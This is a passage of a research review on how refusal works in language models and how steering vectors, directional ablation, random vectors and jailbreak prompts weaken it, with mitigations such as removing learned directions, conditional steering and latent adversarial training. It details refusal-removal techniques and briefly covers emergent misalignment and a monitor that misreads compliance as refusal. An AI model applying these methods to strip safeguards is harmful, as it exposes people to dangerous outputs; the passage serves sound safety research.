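Graders based on harmfulness have a different weakness. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that an answer can contain toxic language without doing what the user asked, and that a harmful answer can be written in neutral language. HarmBench's grader instead checks for the requested behaviour. Other graders rate the quality of the answer. One procedure in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives every refusal a score of zero and combines two ratings from 1 to 5 for the other answers. It converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1 and counts only scores above 0.5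 as successes. An answer that doesn't refuse but gets 1 on both ratings also scores zero.

More attempts can also inflate the rate. In some of the tests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack counts as successful if any one of several answers lacks a refusal phrase. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of avoiding those phrases by accident, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Trying several steering strengths on a request and keeping the best answer can inflate the rate in the same way.

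Young measured how much graders disagree about edited models. Over the first 100 tokens of an answer, phrase matching and WildGuard gave almost the same average refusal rate across 42 edited models, but for individual models they differed by an average of 7 percentage points, in either direction. Over full answers, phrase matching gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher, mostly because it matched phrases that appeared later in the text, so it doesn't always overstate an attack's success.

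In Young's tests, phrase matching and WildGuard also agreed less on individual answers after editing. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, fell from 0.73 on the original models to 0.40 on the larger edited ones. WildGuard's kappa with a second grader model was much higher, at 0.82, but two models can make the same mistakes. Nobody has checked WildGuard against human judgements on edited models. Studies that use human graders often rely on only one or a few, as *AlcaTRAz* (2026) notes.

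Even a perfect refusal grader wouldn't measure how much help an attacker gets. Young cites an earlier experiment in which removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

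## What does steering reveal about how refusal works?

If adding a vector makes a model refuse and subtracting it makes the model comply, the vector can control refusal. This doesn't prove that the model uses the same vector when it refuses on its own. Suppose a model refuses whenever two entries of an activation, x and y, add up to more than 1, and that y is 0 for every prompt. An experimenter can cause refusals by adding 2 to y and prevent most of them by subtracting 2, even though every ordinary refusal comes from x.

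Directional ablation is a better test because it removes only what is already there. In this model, setting y to 0 would change nothing, while setting x to 0 would end the refusals. Even then, the experimenter wouldn't know whether x represents the decision to refuse or something the decision depends on, such as whether the request is harmful.

If refusal depends on a single direction, the same vector should change whether the model refuses when applied at the request, the template tokens or the start of the answer, as long as it is applied before the reply is largely determined. If refusal depends on several directions, different vectors should work at each of these places, and removing several directions at once should work better than removing one. If the model represents harm separately from refusal, a harm vector should have the most effect at the request and a refusal vector at the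 template tokens. It's possible that neither vector would stop an answer already under way.

### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues proposed the single-direction account of refusal after finding that ablating one vector in each of 13 models stopped most refusals. Those refusals must have depended on something the vector represented, but ablating other vectors might also stop them.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to cause refusals when added and end them when ablated, while changing the answers to harmless requests as little as possible. They found cones of such vectors in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone contains every mixture of a few base vectors in which no amount is negative. If the base vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Every model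 tested had cones with up to five base vectors, all at right angles to one another. In cones with more base vectors, more of the mixtures worked poorly, especially in small models.

Vectors at right angles can still act through the same mechanism, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a vector at right angles to the difference-of-means vector, activations in later layers also contained less of the difference-of-means vector. They therefore searched for vectors that didn't affect each other this way at any layer, measured at the last prompt token. They found several in each model, but each new one tended to work less well than the one before.

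In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose each time another of these independent vectors was ablated. Ablating four or more together gave a higher rate than ablating the difference-of-means vector. Ablating several difference-of-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar gain. These results are hard to explain if refusal has only one direction.

But training finds vectors that can control refusal, whether or not the model ordinarily uses them. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their vectors to reproduce the same replies, which they generated by steering with the difference-of-means vector. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

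Researchers ran an automated search for a suffix that would reduce the presence of one of the independent vectors in the activations, to test whether text could affect it. The search found suffixes that did so, and they got the model to comply 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the vector did. Text can therefore affect this vector. But the search also directly rewarded suffixes that made the model begin its response compliantly, so the compliance may have had another cause, and ordinary prompts may never have the same effect.

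### Many ways to cause a refusal

Models also refuse requests that aren't harmful, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a difference-of-means vector for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between two of these vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

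The researchers tested the vectors on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and the older Qwen-7B. The table gives the range across the 11 vectors, then the result for one vector computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds. They chose the test set so that, without steering, each model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. They measured ablation on a separate pool of harmful requests that the model normally refused.

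| | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused after adding a vector | 92–100% | 65–100% | 50–97% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding a vector | 93–100% | 70–100% | 47–100% |
| Refusals ended by ablating one vector | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| Refusals ended by ablating the mixed vector | 81% | 70% | 87% |

Adding almost any of the 11 vectors could make a model refuse nearly everything, but ablating just one usually left most refusals in place. This resembles the example with x and y, where adding to y causes refusals that normally come from x. Steering this strongly also hides differences between the vectors, because refusal rates can't exceed 100%. Weaker steering gave a similar pattern, though the vectors for unclear or impossible requests took effect a little more gradually.

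The vectors did change the wording of the refusals. A vector from questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it was an AI, while one from incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core, with additional features for particular subjects and styles. The mixed vector's success supports the idea of a common core and shows that a single well-chosen direction can still remove most refusals. The researchers say their interventions don't establish that the directions cause refusal in ordinary use.

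Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar overlap between refusing a harmful request and declining a question the model can't answer. They used 213 sets of four prompts, matched so that the topic and format were the same whether or not the model should refuse. The cosine similarity between the two refusal directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained to spot safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

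They also report that 92–95% of each direction's length lies along the line midway between the two. This figure makes the overlap look larger than it is, because even two directions at right angles would score 71%. Cosine similarity gives a better idea of how much they share.

Some models may not have a single usable refusal direction. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found the refusal signal spread across many directions in the models it studied.

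### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The usual contrast between requests doesn't separate harm from refusal, so in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by token position. They read activations from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token before the answer.

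Cases where a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one helped separate harmfulness from refusal. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the last template token they were closer to those for accepted requests. When it refused a harmless request, its activations were closer to those for other harmless requests at the first position and to those for refused requests at the second. Activations at the end of the request therefore mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

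The template tokens also affected behaviour. Omitting those after the request lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The models still refused most harmful requests, so these tokens strengthen refusal but are not its only source.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harm vector at the end of the request and a refusal vector at the end of the template. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. The researchers added each vector to all the tokens of harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harm vector produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal vector in up to 100%, but the harm vector was much less effective in the other two models.

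The harm vector and the refusal vector can both cause refusals, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether requests such as how to kill the lights in a room could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". A vector that makes a request seem harmful should produce "Certainly", while one that promotes refusal should produce "No". The harm vector changed the answer to "Certainly", and the refusal vector left it at "No".

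This is good evidence that the harm vector does more than promote refusal, because here it led the model to answer affirmatively. The evidence about the refusal vector is weaker. If it made the request seem more harmful but also pushed the model strongly towards the word "No", the answer would still be "No". So we can't rule out that the refusal vector also affects the model's judgement of harm.

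The test also works better on some models than others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that a harm vector reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, it seemed to reverse 23%, but in a repeat with vectors of matched length and a random-vector control, it reversed none and pushed the replies towards "safe".

The angle between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B were closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly at right angles in the late ones. A tester who reads a single vector from the middle layers may therefore get a mixture of both.

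### From recognition to refusal

A model that recognises harm normally refuses, but the refusal depends on further processing. According to *Knowing without Acting* (2026), strengthening the harm signal in intact Qwen2.5 and Mistral models led to refusal in over 93% of the cases where the steering took effect. After the experimenters disabled the attention heads involved in refusing, even a very strong harm signal no longer increased refusals.

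*SafeDepth* (2026) reports a similar result for models that can skip some of their layers. A simple classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones well before the last layer, but running or skipping a later layer could still determine whether the model refused.

A refusal vector doesn't show what information refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson studied this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of matched requests. He copied part of the activation from one request into a run on its partner, then measured how much the signals for refusal and moral judgement shifted. When he copied the 16 directions most closely tied to moral content, the judgement signal shifted by 66% of the full effect and the refusal signal by only 24%. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend mostly on a narrower signal for harm, although the sample was too small to establish how large the difference is.

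Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. At the layer chosen for the comparison, its refusal signal moved by 85% of the full effect and its judgement signal by 79%. Ablating refusal also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while random ablations left it at about 75%. In OLMo, ablating refusal barely changed this accuracy, so whether the operation damages moral judgement can depend on the model.

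How a model represents the user can also affect whether it refuses. *Who's asking?* (2024) gave models different user personas, either by describing the user in the prompt or by adding a steering vector, and found that some personas made refusal more likely. For example, with a close-minded user, a model declined to write a podcast episode presenting unscientific views about a disease, whether the persona came from the prompt or from a vector. A vector can therefore change refusal by changing how the model represents the user, even if it isn't a refusal vector in the usual sense.

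### Template tokens and answer tokens

Steering only the template tokens is enough to change refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) added a refusal vector at two template tokens during prefill and did not steer the answer. In all eight models tested, adding the vector raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random vectors moved it by at most 0.02. Subtracting the vector reversed 41% to 92% of the extra refusal that inserted text had caused. This is better evidence that models ordinarily use the vector to refuse than adding it to an unrelated prompt, because it links the vector to a change that text can produce.

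The result fits the prediction that a refusal vector should work at the template tokens. But we would expect the same result if the model had a single refusal direction. To test whether harm and refusal are separated by position, someone would have to add each vector to the request alone and to the template tokens alone. Zhao and colleagues extracted their vectors from different positions but added both to the whole request.

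A refusal signal may be present at the answer tokens without having any effect. Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and computed new harm and refusal directions from them. With some jailbreak prompts, both signals were strong in the answer, yet the model kept writing harmful text. They attribute this to the refusal signal coming too late to change an answer the model has already committed to. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the signal at that point. A monitor that relied on this signal could report a refusal while the model was complying.

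Even in the middle of an answer, template tokens seem to reveal the model's assessment of harm more clearly than ordinary answer tokens do. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the template tokens that mark the assistant's turn deep inside a harmful answer. A classifier could detect the harm much more clearly at the inserted tokens than at the last word the model had written.

### Does safety training stop after the first few tokens?

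*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers one reason why a refusal signal might come too late. It claims that standard safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with an apology, which leads to a refusal. If something gets the model past this opening, it continues much as a model without safety training would. The paper proposes protecting the early tokens during further training, and notes that safety may have other kinds of depth.

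Later work suggests that this is a result of the training method rather than a fixed property of language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Standard preference training had some effect beyond the opening, with an average suppression across three models of 3.3 on the paper's scale between tokens 20 and 100. The average was 9.0 for models trained in stages, which also held up better when an attacker wrote the opening of the answer for them.

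Steering only the opening of a response might be enough if the model rarely switches to refusal after a compliant start. To use invented numbers, suppose it has a 1% chance of switching at each sentence. Over 20 sentences, the chance that it refuses at some point is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If deeper training raises the chance to 10% per sentence, the total becomes 88%, so the model would probably go back to refusing once the vector was removed.

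Steering that starts late has the opposite problem. If the model has already written an apology, a vector that promotes compliance has to overcome that text as well as the refusal signal. If it is already complying, a refusal vector has to interrupt text that makes further compliance likely. Both effects follow from the claim about early tokens, but these two papers studied training and didn't test steering schedules. Testers should also judge complete answers, because a compliant opening could still turn into a refusal.

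### When a model reasons before it answers

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the answer may begin hundreds of tokens after the model starts reasoning about the request. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects refusal steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused.

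They computed difference-of-means vectors from 100 refused harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. They read one vector at the marker that ends the request and the other at the marker that ends the reasoning. Wherever they had read the vector, they applied it at every token. They then kept the model's original reasoning and regenerated only the answer, removed the reasoning, or let the model write new reasoning under steering. In a last test, they gave the model this rewritten reasoning with steering switched off:

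| Reasoning | Where they read the vector | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | Off | 0% |
| Original | End of the request | On | 39% |
| Original | End of the reasoning | On | 43% |
| Removed | End of the request | On | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | End of the request | On | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | – | Off | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, steering failed on more than half of the requests. The vector shifted the activations but did not remove the written arguments for refusing. The model could still attend to those arguments while generating the answer, which could restore the refusal signal that the vector had weakened. The two vectors' success rates, 39% and 43%, are too close to rank with only 100 requests.

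When the model could rewrite its reasoning, steering changed that reasoning as well. Steering slightly towards compliance at the start could lead to a different line of argument that made the answer more likely to comply. The steered reasoning that Yang and colleagues looked at left out the ethical objections found in the original. They didn't check whether this happened in every example, or whether those objections caused the refusals.

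The rewritten text accounted for a large part of the effect, producing 48% compliance without steering. The refusal signal from the request was still intact in that test, which may explain why the model did not comply with the other 52% of requests. Steering alone produced 39% compliance. If the two methods worked independently, at least one would succeed on about 68% of requests (1 − 0.61 × 0.52). Together they produced 94% compliance, so they seem to reinforce each other.

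The 70% result is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues take it as evidence that the original reasoning works against steering, but some of the compliance may have come simply from removing the reasoning. That is a large change to a model trained to reason, and their results don't include a test with no reasoning and no steering.

The choice of grader also mattered. On 50 hand-labelled replies, phrase matching detected only 36% of the refusals, while a guard model detected 84%. Reasoning models often refuse without using the standard phrases, so phrase matching would have greatly overstated the success of steering.

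These results come from one small model, but text alone, without a steering vector, can also change whether another model refuses. Reblitz-Richardson supplied the beginning of the reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Reasoning that treated a harmless request as suspicious made the model refuse in all 7 cases. Reasoning that excused a harmful request made it comply in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when he repeated the test. The activations also moved along the refusal direction, but about one in five random directions showed an equally large change. Reasoning can therefore reverse a refusal, but these results don't show that it does so through the refusal vector.

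In a reasoning model, steering that starts only after the reasoning is finished will probably have less effect than steering from the beginning. If steering stops when the reasoning ends, the text already written may still favour compliance. A test that keeps the old reasoning measures how well the vector can overcome written arguments, while a test that lets the model reason again also measures how the vector changes those arguments.

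## Can steering for another purpose weaken refusal by accident?

A steering vector can weaken refusal even if nobody built it for that purpose. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse-autoencoder feature for Portuguese. The model replied in Portuguese, as intended, but also complied with a harmful request that it normally refuses.

One possible reason is that a vector for a language, a tone or a personality trait may also point partly along or against the model's refusal direction.

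### Calculating the overlap

Let u be the refusal vector scaled to length 1. The dot product u·h then measures how far an activation h extends in the direction of refusal. Adding another vector v at strength α changes this to

u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v)

The shift, α(u·v), is the same for every prompt. Its size depends on the strength α, the length of v and the angle between u and v.

Suppose activations have two entries, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the model refuses whenever the refusal component is above 5. A vector meant to make the tone friendlier is (1, −2), so u·v = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. A harmful request has the activation (5, 5) and a harmless one has (1, 3). At a strength of 3, their refusal components are:

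| Request | No steering | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Adding the vector makes the model comply with the harmful request. Subtracting it, perhaps to make the tone more formal, makes the model refuse the harmless one. If u·v were +1, the last two columns would swap. Real models have no such sharp threshold, and later layers transform the sum, so the formula gives the shift at one layer rather than the resulting behaviour.

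### Nine traits in six models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how well overlap predicts behaviour. They used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. The models were Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, both alone and inside two simple jailbreak prompts. One jailbreak told the model to begin with a compliant sentence, and the other forbade apologies and typical refusal words.

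A steering vector that has little effect on refusal when requests are plain can have a much larger effect when combined with a jailbreak. Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait, but the change on plain requests was usually below 15 points. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average change across traits and strengths was 3.3 points on plain requests, 20.6 when the jailbreak prescribed the opening of the response, and 15.6 when it banned apologies.

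A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect. Adding vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised the attack success rate, as one might expect from traits that make a model more agreeable, but adding a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. Subtracting the vectors roughly reversed these effects.

Each vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction predicted these differences much better. Li and colleagues measured this overlap as cosine similarity and compared it with how quickly the attack success rate rose as the strength increased. With the prescribed opening, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest Qwen model showed no such relationship with that opening (0.15), but it did with plain requests (−0.82) and with the ban on apologies (−0.94).

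The fitted lines were steeper for the larger models. A cosine similarity of −0.1 corresponds to an extra 19 points of attack success per unit of strength in Qwen2.5-32B, but only about 4 in Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. That may be so, but the shift in the formula also depends on the length of v, which cosine similarity does not measure. If the vectors for the larger models were longer, the lines for those models would be steeper even if all the models were equally sensitive.

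The side effects on harmless requests fit the same explanation. In the Qwen models, increasing the strength of the self-awareness vector, which points against refusal, lowered the rate of false refusals. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, sharply raised that rate.

To test whether the overlap causes the change, Li and colleagues removed it from each vector before steering:

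v′ = v − (u·v)u

In the example above, removing the overlap with u turns (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2), whose dot product with u is zero, so the harmful request would keep its refusal component of 7. If overlap fully explained the change in attack success rate, removing it should return the rate to its unsteered level. In the five larger models, the changes typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. For Qwen2.5-14B with the prescribed opening, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

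Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why removing the refusal component from a steering vector helps only a little, despite the strong correlation. A vector that opposes the measured refusal direction may also oppose other refusal directions, and the removal leaves that opposition in place. Later layers can also recreate the removed component.

The study can't show which token positions are riskiest, because the paper describes the steering in one place as applied to the prompt tokens and in another as applied to every position after the prompt.

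### Random vectors

Korznikov and colleagues tested random vectors in their main experiment, not just as a control. They used models of 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and FalconH1 families. Without steering, no model complied with any JailbreakBench request. The researchers added each vector to both prompt and answer tokens but left out special tokens, such as the marker that opens a turn.

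Random vectors raised the compliance rate from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. When the experimenters varied the strength on a single request, Llama 3.1 8B reached 18% at the highest strength, while Falcon3-7B peaked at 3% before its rate fell as its answers became incoherent. The grader counted incoherent answers as safe, so they can't explain the compliance. In a human check of 100 answers that the grader had labeled harmful, 94 were harmful.

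The experimenters then tried 1,000 random vectors on all 100 requests, at strengths chosen to preserve the models' general ability. The average compliance rate was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama complied with 13% of requests involving fraud or deception but only 0.1% of those involving sexual content or economic harm.

Steering with sparse-autoencoder features was at least as risky as steering with random vectors. On the single request, the features raised compliance 1 to 4 percentage points above the rate for random vectors under the same conditions. On the full set, compliance also averaged 4.6%, though at a different layer. Of 1,000 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one request and 353 with at least five. The most effective features represented harmless things such as modal verbs or lists of options.

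One of these features, for brand identity, also weakened the model's refusals when applied through a public steering service run by Goodfire, an interpretability company. With the service's default settings, the model sometimes opened with a disclaimer and then did what the user asked. A customer who only wanted a certain writing style could weaken refusals without noticing.

### Overlap or general disturbance?

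A random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, so the cosine similarity between a random vector and the refusal direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Adding a random vector as long as the activation would therefore shift the refusal component by only about 1.6% of the activation's length, and half the time the shift would be towards refusal.

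Korznikov and colleagues measured how closely the 30 most harmful features align with the refusal direction, but didn't do the same for the random vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.027, and it was 0.005 for the feature that overcame refusal on the most requests (35 of 100). They conclude that simple alignment with the refusal direction isn't the main way steering weakens refusal. But they tested only one refusal direction, and a model can have several.

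Disturbance can weaken refusal even when the steering vector doesn't overlap with the refusal direction, because normalisation rescales the activation after the vector is added. If the vector is as long as the activation and at right angles to it, normalisation shrinks the original content to 71% of its size. In the two-entry example, a refusal component of 7 would fall to just below 5, and the model would comply. The model would first start complying with requests it only just refuses, which could be why the rates differ so much between categories.

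But the amount of disturbance can't be the whole explanation either. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each made a model comply with the same request, then rescaled the result to the usual length. Averaged over the models, compliance on the 99 other requests was about four times as high with this vector as with other random vectors. If only the amount of disturbance mattered, it would have worked no better than they did. On Falcon3-7B, compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, although the method did poorly on Qwen2.5-32B.

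The successful vectors must therefore have had something in common. Suppose each has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with some direction that promotes compliance and is otherwise random. Averaging 20 of them mostly cancels the random parts but keeps the shared part, so the similarity rises to about 0.22. This would also explain why a single random vector that makes the model comply with one request usually fails on others, since nearly all of it is unrelated to the shared direction. The shared direction could be the refusal direction, another direction with a similar role, or a mixture. Comparing the averaged vector with known refusal directions would help settle which it is.

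The evidence for overlap is better for the trait vectors, because subtracting a vector had roughly the opposite effect to adding it, whereas pure disturbance would weaken refusal in both cases. Li and colleagues also argue against general damage because, they report, scores on two knowledge tests hardly changed, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one of the tests, MMLU, changed by up to 12.3 points. Gemma scored 22% on MMLU before any steering, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test could hardly have revealed damage to that model.

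Li and Kasneci (2026), two members of the same team, got less consistent results in a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* They steered three models with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. In Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, adding the vectors weakened refusal and subtracting them mostly strengthened it. In Llama 3.1 8B, some attacks succeeded more often either way. With AutoDAN, an automated search for jailbreak prompts, the success rate rose by 14.3 points when they added the vectors and by 12.7 when they subtracted them.

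That looks like disturbance, but overlap could produce the same numbers, which are averages over three vectors. Llama's unsteered rate was already close to zero, so it could barely fall. If one vector weakened refusal when added and another weakened it when subtracted, the average would therefore rise in both cases. Separate results for each vector would distinguish the two explanations.

### Vectors taken from fine-tuned models

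Fine-tuning a model on a narrow unsafe task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* whether a steering vector can transfer this effect to a model that has not been fine-tuned.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 6,000 programming requests without answers. At each layer, they averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each prompt and then over the prompts, and used the difference between the two models' averages as the steering vector. They added these vectors to the original model's activations throughout the prompt and at only the first few tokens of the answer.

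The original model gave almost no coherent harmful answers on two sets of harmful requests. The steered model gave more in all 16 categories, even though the vectors came from programming requests. It also gave more than the fine-tuned model on both sets overall and in about half of the categories. Its answers contained less stray code, so they were easier to read and more relevant. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects. As the steering strength increased, misalignment grew, then declined as the output broke down.

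Most of each answer was generated without the vector, so a developer can't make such a vector safe just by switching it off soon after the answer begins.

The vectors may have made the model refuse less without giving it broadly bad aims. Both test sets consist of harmful requests, so a model that merely refused less would also score badly on them. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless, and a vector built from the difference would carry that change. Testing a vector made the same way from harmless fine-tuning would show how much of the effect comes from the unsafe examples. An earlier experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan, which Cao and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence of a broader change. In that experiment, vectors for writing vulnerable code led to harmful answers to open-ended questions.

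### Removing the part that weakens refusal

Subtracting the standard refusal direction from a trait vector helps only a little, so Li and Kasneci searched for the single direction whose removal from the vector best restores refusals on harmful prompts. They measured refusal by the probability of words such as "cannot" in the first four tokens of an answer.

The search has two constraints. The model's answers to questions about the trait must stay close to those it gave with the original vector, and the model must not become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Without these constraints, the easiest solution would be a vector that makes the model refuse everything. Whenever the search violates a constraint, the method gives that constraint more weight.

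They tested the result on plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which the search had never used. The table shows the average attack success rate over all traits and attacks, with the worst combination in brackets:

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
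| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the standard direction undid nearly half of the increase on Qwen2.5-14B but little of it on the other two models. Removing the learned direction brought the average below the unsteered rate on both Qwen models and close to it on Llama. The average can fall below the unsteered rate because the search rewards any increase in refusal that the constraints allow.

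Steering still had most of its intended effect. The average change in the trait was 105% of the original change on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. On Qwen2.5-14B, it dropped to about 75% when the vector was added rather than subtracted. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the rate of false refusals was at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered rate.

The constraints made a large difference. For the corrigibility vector on Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals raised their rate 13.2 points above the unsteered model's, and dropping both constraints raised it by 50.4 points. Removing more than one direction wasn't clearly better. With the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions lowered the attack success rate slightly further but cut the change in the trait from 1.11 to 0.49 on a ten-point scale.

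This is the best-supported remedy so far, although it takes more work than a subtraction. The developer needs white-box access, a set of harmful prompts and a separate search for each vector. The evidence covers only three main traits, so it doesn't show that every useful vector can be separated from its effect on refusal.

### Steering less, and testing with steering on

Lee and colleagues presented conditional steering at the ICLR conference in 2025. The method adds a vector only when the prompt's activations match a chosen condition, and they designed it to make models refuse selected kinds of request. A developer with a style vector could reverse the rule and switch the vector off whenever a request looks harmful.

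The average rates for Qwen2.5-14B allow a rough estimate of the possible benefit. If the condition caught 90% of attacks, the success rate would be 0.9 × 9.0% + 0.1 × 26.8%, or about 10.8%, compared with 26.8% when the vector is always on. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request may get past both the condition and the model. False alarms would also deny harmless users the style they asked for. Nobody has measured either effect for the vectors discussed here.

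In Li and Kasneci's tests, steering at lower strength weakened refusal less. With AutoDAN, the original trait vectors raised the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-14B by 10.2 points at the lowest strength tested, 36.7 at twice that strength and 47.7 at three times. But lower strength also weakens the intended trait. When Bao and colleagues halved the strength of full-sequence steering, it could no longer override contrary instructions.

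It is less certain that steering fewer tokens helps. Four-token steering damages general ability less than full-sequence steering, but that comparison didn't include refusals. Korznikov and colleagues still found failures when they left out the special tokens, and Cao and colleagues still found failures when they steered only the start of the answer.

Whatever precaution the developer takes, they can also repeat the model's safety tests with the vector switched on. This detects a loss of refusal whether it comes from overlap or disturbance. Korznikov and colleagues consider full screening impractical because a vector that breaks refusal on one request often fails to do so on the next. That variation is a good reason to test many requests. If a vector breaks refusal on 5% of requests, a random sample of 10 will show no failures about 60% of the time, while a sample of 100 will show none less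 than 1% of the time. Even if the model refuses all 100, the true failure rate could be nearly 3%.

The tests should include jailbreak prompts, because plain requests revealed only a small part of the change in Qwen2.5-14B. They should also include harmless requests, because some vectors cause false refusals. The developer has to repeat the tests after changing the strength, the layer or the token positions, because a result for one setting may not hold for another.

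## Can a model be trained to resist steering?

Training can make a model much more likely to keep refusing after an attacker removes its refusal direction. How well this works depends on the model and the attack, and some methods also make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a model while it learns and teaches it to behave well despite the attack. Older versions change the text of the prompt. Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations instead, so the attack resembles steering.

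Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a specific target. Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. The inner step leaves the model's weights θ alone and searches for a small change δ to the activations h that makes the harmful answer more likely. The outer step keeps that change in place and adjusts the weights to make the refusal more likely:

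Inner step: choose δ to minimise L(ỹ | x; h + δ), with the length of δ at most ε

Outer step: choose θ to minimise L(y | x; h + δ)

L is again the next-token loss. The two steps alternate, with a new δ for each example. Training on ordinary conversations helps preserve the model's other abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues applied δ only at the prompt tokens, so their attack is a form of prompt-only steering with a different vector at each token.

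In the earlier example, the model refuses when its refusal component is above 5, and a harmful request puts it at 7. If ε is 3, the inner step can lower the component to 4 and make the model comply. The outer step might then raise the component to 9, so that the same attack leaves it at 6 and the model refuses. Training would have strengthened the signal the model already used, which wouldn't help against an attacker who removes that signal completely.

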